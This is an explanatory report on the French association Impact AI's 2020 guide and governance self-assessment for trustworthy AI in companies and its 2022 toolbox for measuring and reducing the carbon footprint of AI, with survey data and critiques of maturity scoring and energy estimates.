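# Impact AI's guides and self-assessment tools for responsible AI in companies

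## What Impact AI is and what it has published for companies

Impact AI is a French association, founded in 2018, in which companies, consultancies, start-ups and schools work together on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. It calls itself a "think and do tank". It commissions opinion surveys and runs events, and its members write practical material for businesses. Two of its texts give companies instructions as well as principles. The first is a guide to trustworthy AI from December 2020, which comes with a self-assessment of governance. The second is a toolbox from October 2022 on the environmental footprint of AI systems. An EU expert group defined "trustworthy AI" in 2019 as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Impact AI has since more often used the term "responsible AI", meaning AI that people design and use in ways that respect ethical principles, the law, people and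 the environment.

### Members and organisation

Microsoft initiated the Impact AI association in March 2018, according to the association's press release *Les Français questionnent l'impact de l'IA en matière de confiance* (2019). Its president at the time, Laurence Lafont, was also chief operating officer of Microsoft France. Impact AI had more than 60 member organisations when it published its *Observatoire de la Notoriété et de l'Image de l'Intelligence Artificielle en France* (2020), and it counted more than 80 in January 2025. Members include large companies, IT services firms, consultancies, start-ups and schools.

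The French trade magazine ActuIA printed about sixty of the names in May 2020. They included the insurers AXA and MAIF, the telecoms operator Orange, the railway company SNCF, the defence group Thales, and several firms that sell advice on AI, such as Accenture, Capgemini and Deloitte. The list also included one trade union, CFE-CGC, which represents managers and professional staff, but no consumer organisation.

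Staff of the member companies lead the working groups. At the end of 2019 there were four, on responsible AI, education, "AI for Good" and an observatory of public opinion. Marcin Detyniecki of AXA ran the group behind the 2020 guide, and Hélène Chinal of Capgemini ran the one on education. Gwendal Bihan, chief executive of the consultancy Axionable and vice-president of Impact AI, led a later taskforce on the environment. So the guidance comes from people who know how a large company approves and runs an AI system. Some of them also sell such systems or advise on them for a living, so they may have a commercial interest in the tools or methods a text recommends.

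By January 2025 the president was Christophe Liénard. Aufaure's policy paper for the think tank La villa numeris lists him as innovation director of Bouygues, a construction and telecoms group. Liénard announced that the association's main projects for 2025 would concern work, health, the environment and training, with a push from the AI Action Summit that France was to host that February. The membership figure and the information about his presidency are from January 2025 and may be out of date. It is unclear how active the association is in 2026.

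### Why companies wrote guides for one another

By 2020, companies could choose from many sets of ethical principles for AI, including those issued in 2019 by the EU's expert group and the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies. But a personnel manager who reads in them that AI should be fair does not learn who in the company should check for fairness, how often, or what to do if a check finds a problem. The members of Impact AI tried to fill this gap with a guide that, as ActuIA described it on publication, follows the EU and OECD principles and adds some thirty case reports in which companies explain how they put a practice in place. Numeum (2021), the trade body of the French digital industry, also called moving from theory to practice arduous in a guide of its own, on which Impact AI was a partner.

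The members also had business reasons. The guide's promoters said that badly used AI can damage a company's strategy, its relations with employees and its reputation. They wanted "trusted AI" to become a synonym for French AI. Writing a guide was also a way to take part in the debate on regulation. The promoters approached the government, which was interested in comparing what companies did with what French and European rules assumed, in order to amend the rules.

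A third of French people still did not trust AI, according to the guide's announcement, which cited a November 2019 Ifop survey. Ifop, a French polling company, ran three yearly surveys for Impact AI, each with about 1,000 adults and an extra sample of about 500 employees.

The "third" is probably too low. Impact AI's release on the 2019 survey put trust at 62 percent, 5 points down on the year before. But Ifop's *Notoriété et image de l'Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2018) had found 63 percent, and 5 points less than that is 58. The same 58 percent appears for 2019 in a later survey by Miquet-Marty, Moreau and Berthelot (2023), in *Observatoire de la notoriété et de l'image de l'intelligence artificielle en France*, and it also fits the rise of 6 points, to 64 percent, that Impact AI announced in 2020. If 58 is right, about 42 percent of French adults did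 not trust AI in 2019. (The release also misdates the interviews to October 2018; they took place from 28 to 31 October 2019.)

Ifop's *Notoriété et image de l'Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2020), based on interviews from the last week of November 2020, appeared soon after the guide and reported that 36 percent of respondents did not trust AI. The margin of error for samples of this size is about 3 points either way, so the 2018 and 2020 results are statistically indistinguishable, and only the dip between them needs explaining.

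The reasons people gave matter more for a guide to company practice. Of those who did not trust AI in 2020, 23 percent chose malicious use as their main reason, 19 percent job losses, and another 19 percent risks to privacy and data. Only 7 percent chose how developers create algorithms and the lack of transparency about it. Better governance inside companies would answer part of this distrust at most. A company can use its own rules to address privacy and transparency, but it can do very little about criminal use of AI, and a good governance procedure may even lead to a decision to automate someone's job.

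The 2018 survey's results on who should guarantee trustworthy AI were somewhat encouraging for companies. Among respondents, 24 percent considered high-tech firms the most credible guarantor, while 8 percent chose public authorities. Another 26 percent preferred that everyone, including scientists and civil society, do it together, and 17 percent found nobody credible.

In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, 51 percent of French adults trusted AI and 43 percent did not. Trust had fallen by 13 points since 2020 and distrust had risen by 7. These changes are harder to compare with earlier results because the polling company had changed from Ifop to Viavoice, and 6 percent now gave no answer, whereas the two groups had previously added up to 100 percent. Two thirds of respondents favoured developing tools and methods for trustworthy AI, which is the kind of work Impact AI does.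 However, none of the surveys tested whether people trust a company more once it has a charter or a committee.

### The basic concepts, with one example

Suppose a retailer receives 5,000 job applications a year and buys software that scores each one. The recruiters then look only at the 500 highest-scoring applications.

AI governance is the set of roles, rules and procedures that determine whether the retailer buys this software, who must approve it, who monitors its results and who may stop it. An ethics charter is a short document stating the principles that the company's AI must follow. The retailer's charter might say that no machine rejects a candidate on its own. That principle has no effect in the recruitment office until someone turns it into a procedure, such as having a recruiter read a random sample of the 4,500 applications with low scores. Charters were still rare in late 2024,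 when *Observatoire de l'IA responsable en entreprise* (Moreau, Carré de Bonnechose and Miquet-Marty, 2025) found that 9 percent of private-sector employees knew of one on AI at their company.

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats groups of people, and it can arise from the system's data, design or use. If the supplier trained the software on the files of past recruits, most of them men without career breaks, the software may mark down applicants who took parental leave. The retailer can check for bias by comparing the shares of men and women who reach the shortlist. If 12 of every 100 men but only 8 of every 100 women reach it, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. This difference does not prove bias, because the two groups may differ in experience or qualifications, so the next step is to compare men and women whose applications are otherwise alike.

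Transparency means telling applicants that software scores their applications, for what purpose and on what data. Explainability means being able to tell an applicant, in terms they can use, why the software gave a particular score. For example, "The post requires a forklift licence and your application mentions none" explains a score in a way that a table of numerical weights does not. A company can be fully transparent about a system even if it cannot explain the system's individual scores.

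In a self-assessment, the retailer fills in a questionnaire or grid about its own practices, and nobody from outside checks the answers. The result is often a maturity level, which shows how far the company has developed a practice. For example, at the lowest level the retailer has never compared the shortlist rates of men and women. At a middle level, one recruiter compares them on her own initiative. At the highest level, the personnel department compares them every quarter, and a named manager has to act on the findings. Impact AI's 2020 tool uses five levels for each of four themes. A maturity level describes how well the company checks its software. The software can still be biased at the highest level, but the company is more likely to find out.

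In the survey by Moreau and colleagues, interviewers showed employees a definition of responsible AI that includes all these ideas. Under this definition, AI should respect ethical principles, be transparent, minimize risk and bias, protect data, make explainable choices and support social inclusion. It should also improve human well-being without social, environmental or health damage. The retailer could produce evidence on most of the first half of that list. But there is no agreed measure of well-being, so a company's claim to meet the whole definition would be hard to support.

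### The publications

Impact AI has published four practical resources for companies, counting the 2025 survey, which describes the current situation but gives no instructions.

| Date | Title | Authors | Format | Intended reader | Availability in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Practical guide for a trustworthy AI | 16 members, among them AXA, MAIF, Orange, Microsoft, Thales, Deloitte and PwC | Guide with some thirty case reports and a self-assessment | Companies of any size that use AI; also the government | The full guide on impact-ai.fr did not open; ActuIA's summary is online |
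| March 2022 | *Fiches pratiques numériques* (practical sheets) | Impact AI; individual authors unknown | PDF | Unknown | The PDF on impact-ai.fr did not open |
| October 2022 | Toolbox for a green AI approach | Axionable, DC Brain, Intel, Microsoft and Orange, for Impact AI | Long article in three parts: understanding, measuring, reducing | Companies that want to start reducing the footprint of their AI | Online at ActuIA |
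| January 2025 | *Observatoire de l'IA responsable en entreprise* | Moreau and colleagues, of Viavoice and the foresight centre GCF, with KPMG France and BNP Paribas as partners | Survey of 1,000 private-sector employees | Companies and the public | Full report online |

The 2022 practical sheets are the most obscure item. The toolbox lists them as further reading at the end of its part on understanding the footprint of AI, next to a government guide to buying digital equipment responsibly and a study by the French telecoms regulator. This placement suggests that the sheets cover an environmental subject, but doesn't confirm it. The title is also ambiguous, because *fiches pratiques numériques* can mean sheets about digital technology or sheets in digital form. The month given for the sheets comes from the file's address.

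There are fewer sources on Impact AI's work after 2022. *Impact AI*, ActuIA magazine's index of its articles on the association, has nine entries and ends in December 2022. This may reflect the magazine's coverage more than the association's activity, since Impact AI went on to commission the surveys of 2023 and 2025. It may well have issued guides on generative AI, on AI agents or on the subjects that Liénard named for 2025, but none has been found so far. Both of the main known guidance texts are older than ChatGPT.

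The same index shows how easily other organisations' work can be mistaken for Impact AI's. From 25 May to 5 June 2020, the association held explor'ia, an online event with 40 live conferences and about a hundred pieces of teaching material for students, professionals and the general public. The Laboratoire de l'Égalité, a French association for equality between women and men, presented its "Pact for Equal Artificial Intelligence" there with the carmaker Renault and the energy company Engie. Impact AI hosted the event, but the pact is not its work. Impact AI's own material for the event included a map of AI training courses, made for students and published on its website.

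The index also includes Orange's data and AI ethics council, which has eleven members from inside and outside the technology world. Orange belongs to Impact AI but set up the council for itself in 2021. In December 2022, Impact AI and datacraft, a French network of data scientists, held an "AI Act Day" to prepare companies for the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for providers and users of AI according to risk. The Act was still a draft then, and the EU adopted the final text in 2024, so a recording of the day is useful for understanding the thinking behind the law but not for complying with it.

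## The 2020 guide to trustworthy AI and its governance self-assessment

Impact AI released its practical guide to trustworthy AI in the second week of December 2020. The full text no longer opens on Impact AI's website, so this account of the guide's principles, case reports and self-assessment is based on the launch announcement that ActuIA published.

Sixteen members contributed, led by Marcin Detyniecki, AXA's chief data scientist and head of research and development. Eight are large companies: the insurers AXA, MAIF and Macif, plus Microsoft, Orange, Schneider Electric, Thales and SNCF Réseau, which runs the French rail network. Deloitte France, PwC France and Axionable are consultancies. The other five are the public research body CEA, the business school Grenoble École de Management, the Institute of Actuaries, the women's network Cercle InterElles and the data science non-profit Substra.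 The announcement mentions start-ups and small firms too, but the list includes no small business that merely uses AI, so the practices probably come mostly from organisations with their own lawyers and data teams.

Renaud Vedel, then the French government's national coordinator for AI, wrote the preface, which gave the guide some official standing but no legal force.

Detyniecki admitted at the launch that nobody had all the technical answers to guarantee a flawless AI. This is a good argument for a guide to governance. If no test can rule out every fault in a retailer's recruitment software, someone in the company has to keep looking for faults while the software is in use, and someone needs the power to switch it off.

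The self-assessment has four themes (ethical principles, sponsorship, governance model, and protocols and tools), each with five maturity levels. The announcement lists the themes but does not include the questions or the wording of the levels. The questions and evidence suggested here under each theme are therefore an interpretation. The examples come from what contributors have published about themselves, mostly since 2020.

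### Ethical principles

Here, a company determines which principles its AI must follow and whether staff can apply them. A project that the company changed or dropped because of its ethics charter would be better evidence than the charter itself, since almost any company can write a charter in a few meetings.

In November 2022, Orange adopted a group-wide charter with six principles. They include human supervision, non-discrimination, privacy and clear communication about the purpose of its AI systems, so the charter covers both algorithmic bias and transparency. Explainability does not appear in any of the six headings. Orange (2022) also committed to developing processes for applying the principles. A company in that position, with a charter but not yet all the procedures to apply it, could accurately give itself a high level for principles and a low one for tools.

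Charters also become outdated. Since 2020, contributors have had to write rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. CEA has a separate charter for generative AI that takes account of the EU AI Act's principles, including transparency and human control (CEA, 2026).

A published document is weak evidence of what a company does. Many companies publish an AI strategy, but how they put it into practice is less clear, according to *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), the AI Company Data Initiative's report on how companies govern AI.

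### Sponsorship

A sponsor is a senior person who backs responsible AI with authority and money. Evidence of one would be a named executive, a budget, and ideally a launch the executive delayed because the checks were not finished.

In 2024, for example, the insurer MAIF drew thirty employees by lot from its entire staff, none of whom had volunteered. Over four days they heard experts and worked out the conditions under which MAIF could successfully bring generative AI into its work. In MAIF's *Propositions de la Convention salariée sur l’Intelligence Artificielle générative* (2024), the thirty report that the chief executive, Pascal Demurger, promised to read every proposal and explain any rejection. That is a fairly strong sign of sponsorship, because employees can check whether he kept his word. However, the question they were given presupposed that MAIF would use generative AI, and the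 thirty still asked for a strong commitment from the top.

Stéphane Richard, then Orange's chief executive, chaired the company's new data and AI ethics council, according to Science and You's *3 Questions to Sabine Martin, Orange Regional Director for Lorraine*. By November 2022, Michaël Trabbia, the chief technology and innovation officer, was chairing it on the chief executive's behalf. Having an executive as chair gives the council access to senior management but makes it less independent.

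### Governance model

The governance theme covers who makes decisions about an AI system, who may object and who can stop it. As evidence, a company could provide its committee's terms of reference, a list of the systems the committee has reviewed, and the number of systems it rejected.

Orange's ethics council is the best-documented case among the contributors. Orange set it up on 23 March 2021, more than three months after the guide came out, so none of the guide's case reports can be about the council in its current form. Its eleven members come from outside the company, and most are academics in fields such as robotics, law and philosophy.

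Under the procedure Orange first described, an employee, a customer representative or someone outside the company can bring a case to the council. The council studies it and makes a recommendation, and Orange's Executive Committee decides whether to approve it. One of the examples concerned bias, specifically whether the developers of a system had designed it with equality and non-discrimination in mind. Another concerned privacy, because analysing network data to find out why a customer's video service has failed may reveal too much about the customer.

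The council can only advise, and its brief excludes regulatory obligations, according to Orange's *Le Conseil d'Ethique de la Data et de l'IA*. It does monitor how Orange applies the charter. Orange's descriptions of the council don't give the number of cases it has received or how often the Executive Committee has rejected its advice, so outsiders cannot judge what difference it makes.

A July 2026 dispute over an AI tool for Orange's telephone advisers shows why this matters. Remond (2026), in *Utilisation de l'IA chez Orange*, presents the union FOCom's complaint that Orange listens to the advisers' calls constantly, and records and analyses every second call. The union says staff were not told clearly enough when calls are recorded, why, or how the AI analyses them, and it has turned to the CNIL, the French data protection authority.

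This is one side's account, and Remond doesn't mention the ethics council, so it is unclear whether the council ever examined the tool. But the charter's commitment to transparency about the purpose of AI systems is to Orange's customers, and the complaints here come from employees. A manager filling in the self-assessment could reasonably give Orange's governance model a high level, though the advisers might choose a lower one.

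Other contributors keep the decisions inside the company. AXA's *Responsible usage of artificial intelligence* describes a Group AI Governance Forum that steers how the insurer's subsidiaries worldwide adopt its principles. Such a forum is closer than a panel of professors to the people who can stop a project, but it is less independent of the business.

The thirty MAIF employees proposed an ethics and control committee, with representatives of everyone concerned, to work alongside the existing charter. This suggests that MAIF had written principles but no such committee four years after it contributed to a guide on AI governance.

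### Protocols and tools

This part of the assessment covers what a team does before and after it puts a system into use. The evidence would be dated test results with the name of the person who acted on them. For the retailer's recruitment software, this could be the quarterly comparison of how many men and women reach the shortlist. Bias and explainability enter the assessment most directly here, because a company can measure bias and test explainability on real users.

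AXA gives its subsidiaries guidelines and expert reviews, and it also has procedures for customers. According to AXA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the company tells people whenever they are dealing directly with AI and lets them contest automated decisions. The right to contest depends on explainability, since a customer who doesn't know why the system refused a claim can hardly argue against the refusal. In Capgemini's *Conversations IA* (2020), Detyniecki emphasized interpretability, or how well people can follow the way a model reaches its output, as a way to make AI more robust.

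Two companies can hold the same principle and need quite different protocols. MAIF's employees also wanted transparency, and recommended telling customers clearly when generative AI has produced an entire answer, as a chatbot does. But they thought it was sometimes better to say nothing if the information might cause more doubt than benefit. These were proposals, not company policy, but they show how much a company still has to decide when writing a procedure, even after everyone has agreed that AI should be transparent.

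By September 2020, the Substra Foundation, now called Labelia Labs, had built its own, more detailed assessment tool. The foundation's *Growing applications of AI techniques vs. growing concerns* lists among the tool's models ISO 27001, an information security standard with more than 100 assessment points in one annex. Such a tool takes much longer to fill in than a grid with four themes, but it makes a missing test harder for a company to overlook. The foundation also offers certification.

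### Problems with the scoring

In an example invented for this report, a retailer gives itself 4 for ethical principles, 4 for sponsorship, 3 for its governance model and 1 for protocols and tools. A bank gives itself 3 for each theme. Both average 3, but the retailer has a charter and a committed director and has tested almost nothing, while the bank has made reasonable progress on every theme. An applicant whom the software might wrongly mark down would therefore be better off applying to the bank.

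With four themes and five levels, there are 625 possible sets of scores, and 85 of them average exactly 3. An average also treats the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be false. The launch announcement includes no rule for combining the scores, and the tool may well keep them separate. A company that wants a single number could use its lowest score, which is 1 for the retailer and 3 for the bank.

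The result of a maturity assessment also depends on which dimensions it includes and how it rates them, according to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for governing and building AI. Judging by their names, Impact AI's four themes all concern what a company has set up rather than results, such as how many applicants the software wrongly rejected last year.

The person who fills in the grid may be rating their own work. BCG GAMMA, the data science arm of the consultancy BCG, studied more than 1,000 large companies and concluded that 55 percent overestimated their maturity in responsible AI, ActuIA reported. BCG sells advice to companies that want to improve, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but at least some companies probably do overrate themselves. A simple remedy is to have the data team and the personnel department fill in the grid separately,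 then discuss every theme on which they differ by more than one level.

Even if a company answers honestly, its overall score reveals little about any single AI system. The retailer's committee may review everything its data team builds but never see the recruitment software, because the personnel department bought it from a supplier. *Trustworthy AI* (2026), from Thales, one of the guide's contributors, instead puts the individual AI system at the core of a responsible approach.

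The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, combines the two levels. An assessor examines the application first, with numerical measures where possible, and then the organisational requirements, because the application may change once in operation. This order seems better for a company with only a few systems, but a group with hundreds needs some company-wide procedure just to find out which ones to examine.

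Etalab's *L'évaluation d'impact algorithmique* (2021), a French government report on assessing the impact of individual algorithms, describes the method in its subtitle as a tool that has yet to prove itself. These assessments are also commonly self-assessments.

The case reports have a different weakness, which is that members wrote about their own practices and presumably chose which ones to present. Thirty accounts from volunteers show that a practice is possible in certain large organisations, but not how often companies try it and give up, or whether it reduced errors or bias. The number of reports therefore does not prove that this type of AI was mature enough for general use, although Impact AI claimed at the launch that it did, and readers would learn more from a few reports of committees that failed.

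Impact AI's main argument for its method is that each company can adopt it at its own level and according to its context. This helps a firm with twenty employees, which doesn't need a council of eleven experts. Such a firm can name one person to approve new software, write down three rules, and use the scale to find a possible next step. But the same flexibility makes scores hard to compare between companies, since level 3 at that firm and level 3 at AXA would describe very different arrangements. The self-assessment is therefore most useful to a company that compares its score with the previous year's and keeps the evidence for each answer.

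### The 2025 survey of employees

There are no known figures on how many companies have used the guide. The closest figures come from the January 2025 survey, for which Viavoice interviewed 1,000 private-sector employees from 15 to 25 November 2024. Moreau and colleagues found that 9 percent knew of an AI ethics charter at their company, and 9 percent knew of a contact person or committee for AI ethics. Among those who use AI at work, both figures were 25 percent. In the survey, 63 percent did not know of the steps their employer was taking to comply with rules and standards for responsible AI, and another 14 percent gave no clear answer.

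These figures measure awareness, and an employee may never have heard of their company's charter. The interviewers did not ask about Impact AI's guide. The low figures also partly reflect how few people used AI at work in late 2024. Only 31 percent of the sample had done so, and the quarter of them who knew of a charter account for nearly 8 of the 9 percentage points. Most employees who did not use AI at work had little reason to ask about a charter, and only about 2 percent of them knew of one.

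The 25 percent figure is more worrying. Three out of four people who used AI in their jobs did not know of a charter, so any charter that existed could not guide their work.

Employees also rated how far their company had put responsible AI in place, and the average was 4.1 out of 10. Half of them gave 4 or less. The average rose to 4.9 in companies with more than 250 employees and to 6.5 among people who often used AI at work. The meaning of a low mark is uncertain, because someone whose employer has no AI at all might reasonably choose the bottom of the scale. (There is also some confusion about where the bottom is: the question used a scale from 1 to 10, but a note beneath the results defines 0 as "non-existent".)

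The 229 employees who knew of compliance measures could name several. Sixty percent mentioned procedures for managing risk, 55 percent training, 48 percent assessments of ethical impact and risk, and 38 percent a governance structure for supervising AI. The last group is about 87 people, or just under 9 percent of the whole sample, which fits the figure for contacts and committees. More employees mentioned procedures than governance structures, so companies like the retailer in the scoring example, which had a charter and a sponsor but almost no procedures, may be less common than one would suspect. However, staff are more likely to notice a training course or a new rule than a committee that meets at headquarters.

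Impact AI called the survey the first edition of its observatory of responsible AI. No second edition seems to have appeared by December 2026, so there is no later figure to compare with the 9 percent.

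## The 2022 toolbox for reducing AI's environmental footprint

The 2020 self-assessment has no theme for the environment. Impact AI's environment taskforce covered the subject in its 2022 toolbox for "green AI", which means measuring and reducing the environmental footprint of AI systems. The toolbox has no questionnaire or maturity levels, and most of its advice suits companies that train their own models.

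### Understanding the footprint

Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, such as those from burning fuel or from refrigerant leaking out of its data centre's cooling system. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else, including the manufacture of servers, IT services from other firms and the use of the finished product. If a retailer rents computing power, almost all of its AI footprint falls in scope 3, and it depends on suppliers for the figures. Impact AI acknowledged that suppliers often don't provide them.

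The contributors also wanted companies to count the footprint of a system's whole life, from the first idea through training to inference, the use of a trained model to produce outputs. They wrote that inference could account for 80 to 90 percent of a neural network's footprint, although people usually thought first of training. That estimate has held up fairly well. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives up to 90 percent of life-cycle energy for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Yang and Armour (2026) note in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* that Google's figure for all its machine learning was lower, at about three fifths.

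The toolbox also relies on a dated figure. It cites a French study in which users' devices caused 79 percent of the carbon footprint of digital technology and data centres only 16 percent, and argues from this that green AI belongs inside a wider policy on IT equipment. MiNumEco's *Fiche pratique pour l'Achat Responsable de solutions d'Intelligence Artificielle (IA)* (2025), the French state's guide to buying AI, cites a later study by ADEME, the French environmental agency, that put data centres' share at 46 percent for 2022. The two studies may not count the same data centres, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect growth. But a company that only made its laptops last longer would now leave a large part of the footprint unaddressed.

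AI also uses water, metals and minerals, and it creates electronic waste. The first part of the toolbox mentions all of these, but the contributors chose carbon as the only indicator for the other two parts. A company that followed those parts could therefore move to a data centre with lower emissions without noticing that it uses far more water.

### Measuring it

A company can estimate the energy of a training run in advance by counting operations. Software such as Keras Flops or Torchstat counts the basic calculations a model will perform. The company then converts the count into energy, using the efficiency of its hardware, and into carbon, using the local electricity mix. (The toolbox gives the unit as operations per second, but that is a speed, and the method needs a total.) For a whole project, Impact AI offers an approximation:

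Cost ∝ E × D × H

E is the number of operations needed to process one example, D is the number of examples in the training data, and H is the number of training experiments the team runs to try out different settings. The formula comes from *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), and the toolbox reproduces it correctly. Both texts warn that it leaves out the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

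Suppose the retailer trains its own model to score job applications. Assuming 2 × 10⁹ operations per example, 10⁶ examples and 50 experiments, training takes 10¹⁷ operations. If the hardware performs 10¹¹ operations per joule, this uses 10⁶ joules, or about 0.28 kWh. Most neural networks need several passes through the data, and ten passes would use 2.8 kWh. Cutting the 50 experiments to 10 divides either figure by five.

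Fifty experiments is a modest number. Schwartz and colleagues mention a Google project that trained more than 12,800 networks in search of a better design. H is also the easiest factor for a company to reduce without changing the model.

The formula leaves out inference too. This hardly matters for the retailer. If scoring an application also takes 2 × 10⁹ operations, 5,000 applications a year use 100 joules, a hundred-thousandth of the 2.8 kWh. But the formula would leave out most of the footprint of a chatbot that answers a million customers.

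Schwartz and colleagues chose to count operations because the count is the same in every laboratory and on any hardware, which makes research papers comparable. But a company wants to know how much electricity it will use, and that depends heavily on the hardware. In the example, a chip with a tenth of the assumed efficiency would use ten times the energy for the same 10¹⁷ operations.

After a training run, a company can estimate its emissions with ML CO2 Impact, an online calculator from the Quebec AI institute Mila that uses the training time, hardware type, cloud provider and country. The CodeCarbon library tracks the processors' power use during a run, and a developer can add it with a few lines of code.

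To check both tools, Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran 50 models on a workstation plugged into a cheap power meter and filmed the meter's display. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20 to 30 percent too low, partly because it cannot measure the electricity used by the power supply or the cooling. A CodeCarbon reading of 2.8 kWh would therefore mean that the machine drew 3.5 to 4 kWh from the socket. ML CO2 Impact was wrong by up to 40 percent in either direction. Because its calculation uses a constant power draw, its estimates were too high for small models and too low for large ones. It would therefore understate the saving from replacing a large model with a small one. Fischer tested models in use on a single machine, and the errors for training may differ.

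These errors are tolerable by the toolbox's own standard, because Impact AI warned that the results are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than precise figures, mainly useful as a baseline for tracking progress.

### Reducing it

The third part follows a project from idea to retirement. Before development, the company asks whether AI is the right solution or whether something with a smaller footprint would do. If AI is justified, the company sets limits, such as a carbon budget for training and a maximum time per inference. It also defines a minimum acceptable performance and stops optimising once the model reaches it.

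The stopping rule is probably the best idea in the toolbox, because the last improvements can cause so much of a model's emissions. Impact AI cites a speech recognition model for which half of the training emissions came from lowering the word error rate by the final 0.3. But if the retailer defined acceptable performance only as average accuracy, the team might stop before finding out that the model marks down people who took parental leave. The retailer's definition should also include the comparison of men and women.

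During development, the team starts with a simple algorithm and accepts a more complex one only if the gain justifies the resources. It reuses models that others have trained, and it searches for good settings by random or Bayesian methods instead of trying every combination, which lowers H. Once the system is in use, the team retrains it only when performance drops or the data change, and deletes old versions. Eventually the company asks whether it should retire the product. The advice is sensible, but the list is long and doesn't rank the measures or give typical savings, so a small firm would not know where to begin.

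Impact AI "strongly recommends" that companies not use the phrase "carbon neutral AI" in their publicity, following ADEME's position that carbon neutrality only really makes sense for the whole planet. A company may report offsets, such as payments for tree planting, but it must report them separately and never deduct them from its emissions. If the retailer's AI emits 10 tonnes and the retailer buys 10 tonnes of offsets, it reports both numbers, and its footprint is still 10 tonnes. The advice also applies to results from ML CO2 Impact, the calculator the toolbox recommends, which shows how much carbon the cloud provider has offset.

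### The contributors' commercial interests

Two of the toolbox's five main contributors, Intel and Microsoft, sell technology that it covers. Intel makes processors, and the toolbox claims that ordinary processors (CPUs) "excel" at the machine learning that most companies need. It also names Intel's oneAPI as an example of software that lets developers move code between types of hardware. The only appendix summarizes how Microsoft calculates the emissions of customers of its cloud service, Azure.

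This advice may be sound, since many companies need only small models, which run well on CPUs they already own, and buying no new hardware avoids the emissions from making it. But the toolbox provides no measurements comparing the energy that CPUs and specialised chips use for the same task. CodeCarbon was also least reliable on CPUs, the hardware praised in the toolbox. For nearly all the image models that Fischer ran on a CPU alone, the error was more than ten times as large as on a graphics processor.

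The Azure appendix is useful because it comes from Microsoft, and customers could not work out their share of a region's emissions from outside. Microsoft adds up the emissions of the region's data centres, including those from manufacturing equipment, which it normally spreads over six years. It divides the total by all customers' use of the region and multiplies the result by each customer's own use. If a region emitted 1,000 tonnes for 10 million units of use, a customer with 5,000 units would be responsible for 500 kg. However, Microsoft measures use with a metric based on cost, so a customer's share would not reflect electricity savings that don't lower its measured use.

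The toolbox also lists tools from Amazon and Hugging Face, and its advice to consider solutions without AI could reduce business for all five contributors. The commercial influence is therefore limited, but it makes the choice of products less trustworthy than the general steps.

### Measurements of generative AI in use

The toolbox's figures are out of date. It estimates that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, emitted 85 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. That figure doesn't help a company in 2026 that pays for access to a much newer model and doesn't train its own.

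The best measurement from a large provider is Google's. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The figure includes idle machines and cooling, but leaves out training, the user's device and prompts for images or video. Counting only the active AI chips, as many studies do, would have given about 0.10 watt-hours. All the authors work for Google, which benefits from a low number, but they explain their method in far more detail than OpenAI did when its chief executive put an average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours.

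Elsworth and colleagues also list outside estimates, which vary by an order of magnitude. EcoLogits, a free calculator, gave 1.83 to 6.95 watt-hours for a very short answer. The French developer Mistral, working with ADEME, reported 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a typical answer, while Google reported 0.26 millilitres of water. Much of the variation comes from what each study includes. A million customer questions a year would take 240 kWh at Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours each, but almost 7,000 kWh at the top EcoLogits figure.

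The energy used by a median prompt is also a poor guide to heavier uses. Yang and Armour measured 86 models that anyone can download and found that switching on "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. One model used 1,307 watt-hours on their tests with thinking on, while another scored slightly higher without thinking and used only 49 watt-hours. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an AI agent working through tasks one step at a time used 63 times more energy per unit of text than a fully loaded server, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent's tools ran.

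The toolbox's rule about minimum acceptable performance is more useful now than in 2022, but it applies to different decisions. A company that doesn't train models can still choose a smaller one or switch off thinking for simple questions. In each of the three hardware groups Yang and Armour compared, a model without thinking scored within five points of the best while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

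### Later guidance

The closest successor to the toolbox is AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, a 2024 framework from the French standards body and the environment ministry. More than a hundred people worked on it, including four from Orange, but it is not an official French standard. It distinguishes efficient AI, which meets a fixed need with as few resources as possible, from frugal AI, which also questions the need. The retailer would make its recruitment AI more efficient by switching to a smaller model, but if a short form about licences and availability works just as well, it doesn't need the model. Under the framework, a provider may call a service frugal only after demonstrating that no less resource-hungry solution would meet the same objective, whereas the toolbox only recommends asking whether one would.

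AFNOR's formula for the yearly cost of an AI system also fills the biggest gap in E × D × H:

Cost = ax + b + cy

Here, a is the environmental impact of one request, x is the number of requests in the year, b is the fixed impact, including training, c is the impact of each retraining, and y is the number of retrainings. A company must also count failed training runs. AFNOR prefers to calculate emissions from the electricity mix where the computing takes place rather than the mix in the provider's power contracts. Google's published emissions are based on its contracts, so a company following AFNOR would do better to start from Google's energy figure. AFNOR agrees with the toolbox on offsets and does not accept them as a remedy for indirect effects.

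The framework contains 31 good practices. Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), the ministry's summary, ranks its themes by gain relative to effort, which should help small firms that don't know where to begin. But the ranking is based on the opinions of 83 participants rather than measurements, and it doesn't account for rebound effects, where cheaper AI leads people to use more of it.

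Companies that want something shorter can use Ecolab's *Engagement kit for frugal artificial intelligence within your organisation* (2025). Unlike the toolbox, the kit assigns each of its practices, 15 in total, to a person or department. For example, the project's steering committee defines the need for AI, and management appoints someone to coordinate the rest. MiNumEco's guide is even more practical for a company that buys its AI, because it supplies template contract clauses and questions for suppliers. The retailer could ask whether the supplier measured the impact of its training runs, which the retailer could not calculate itself.

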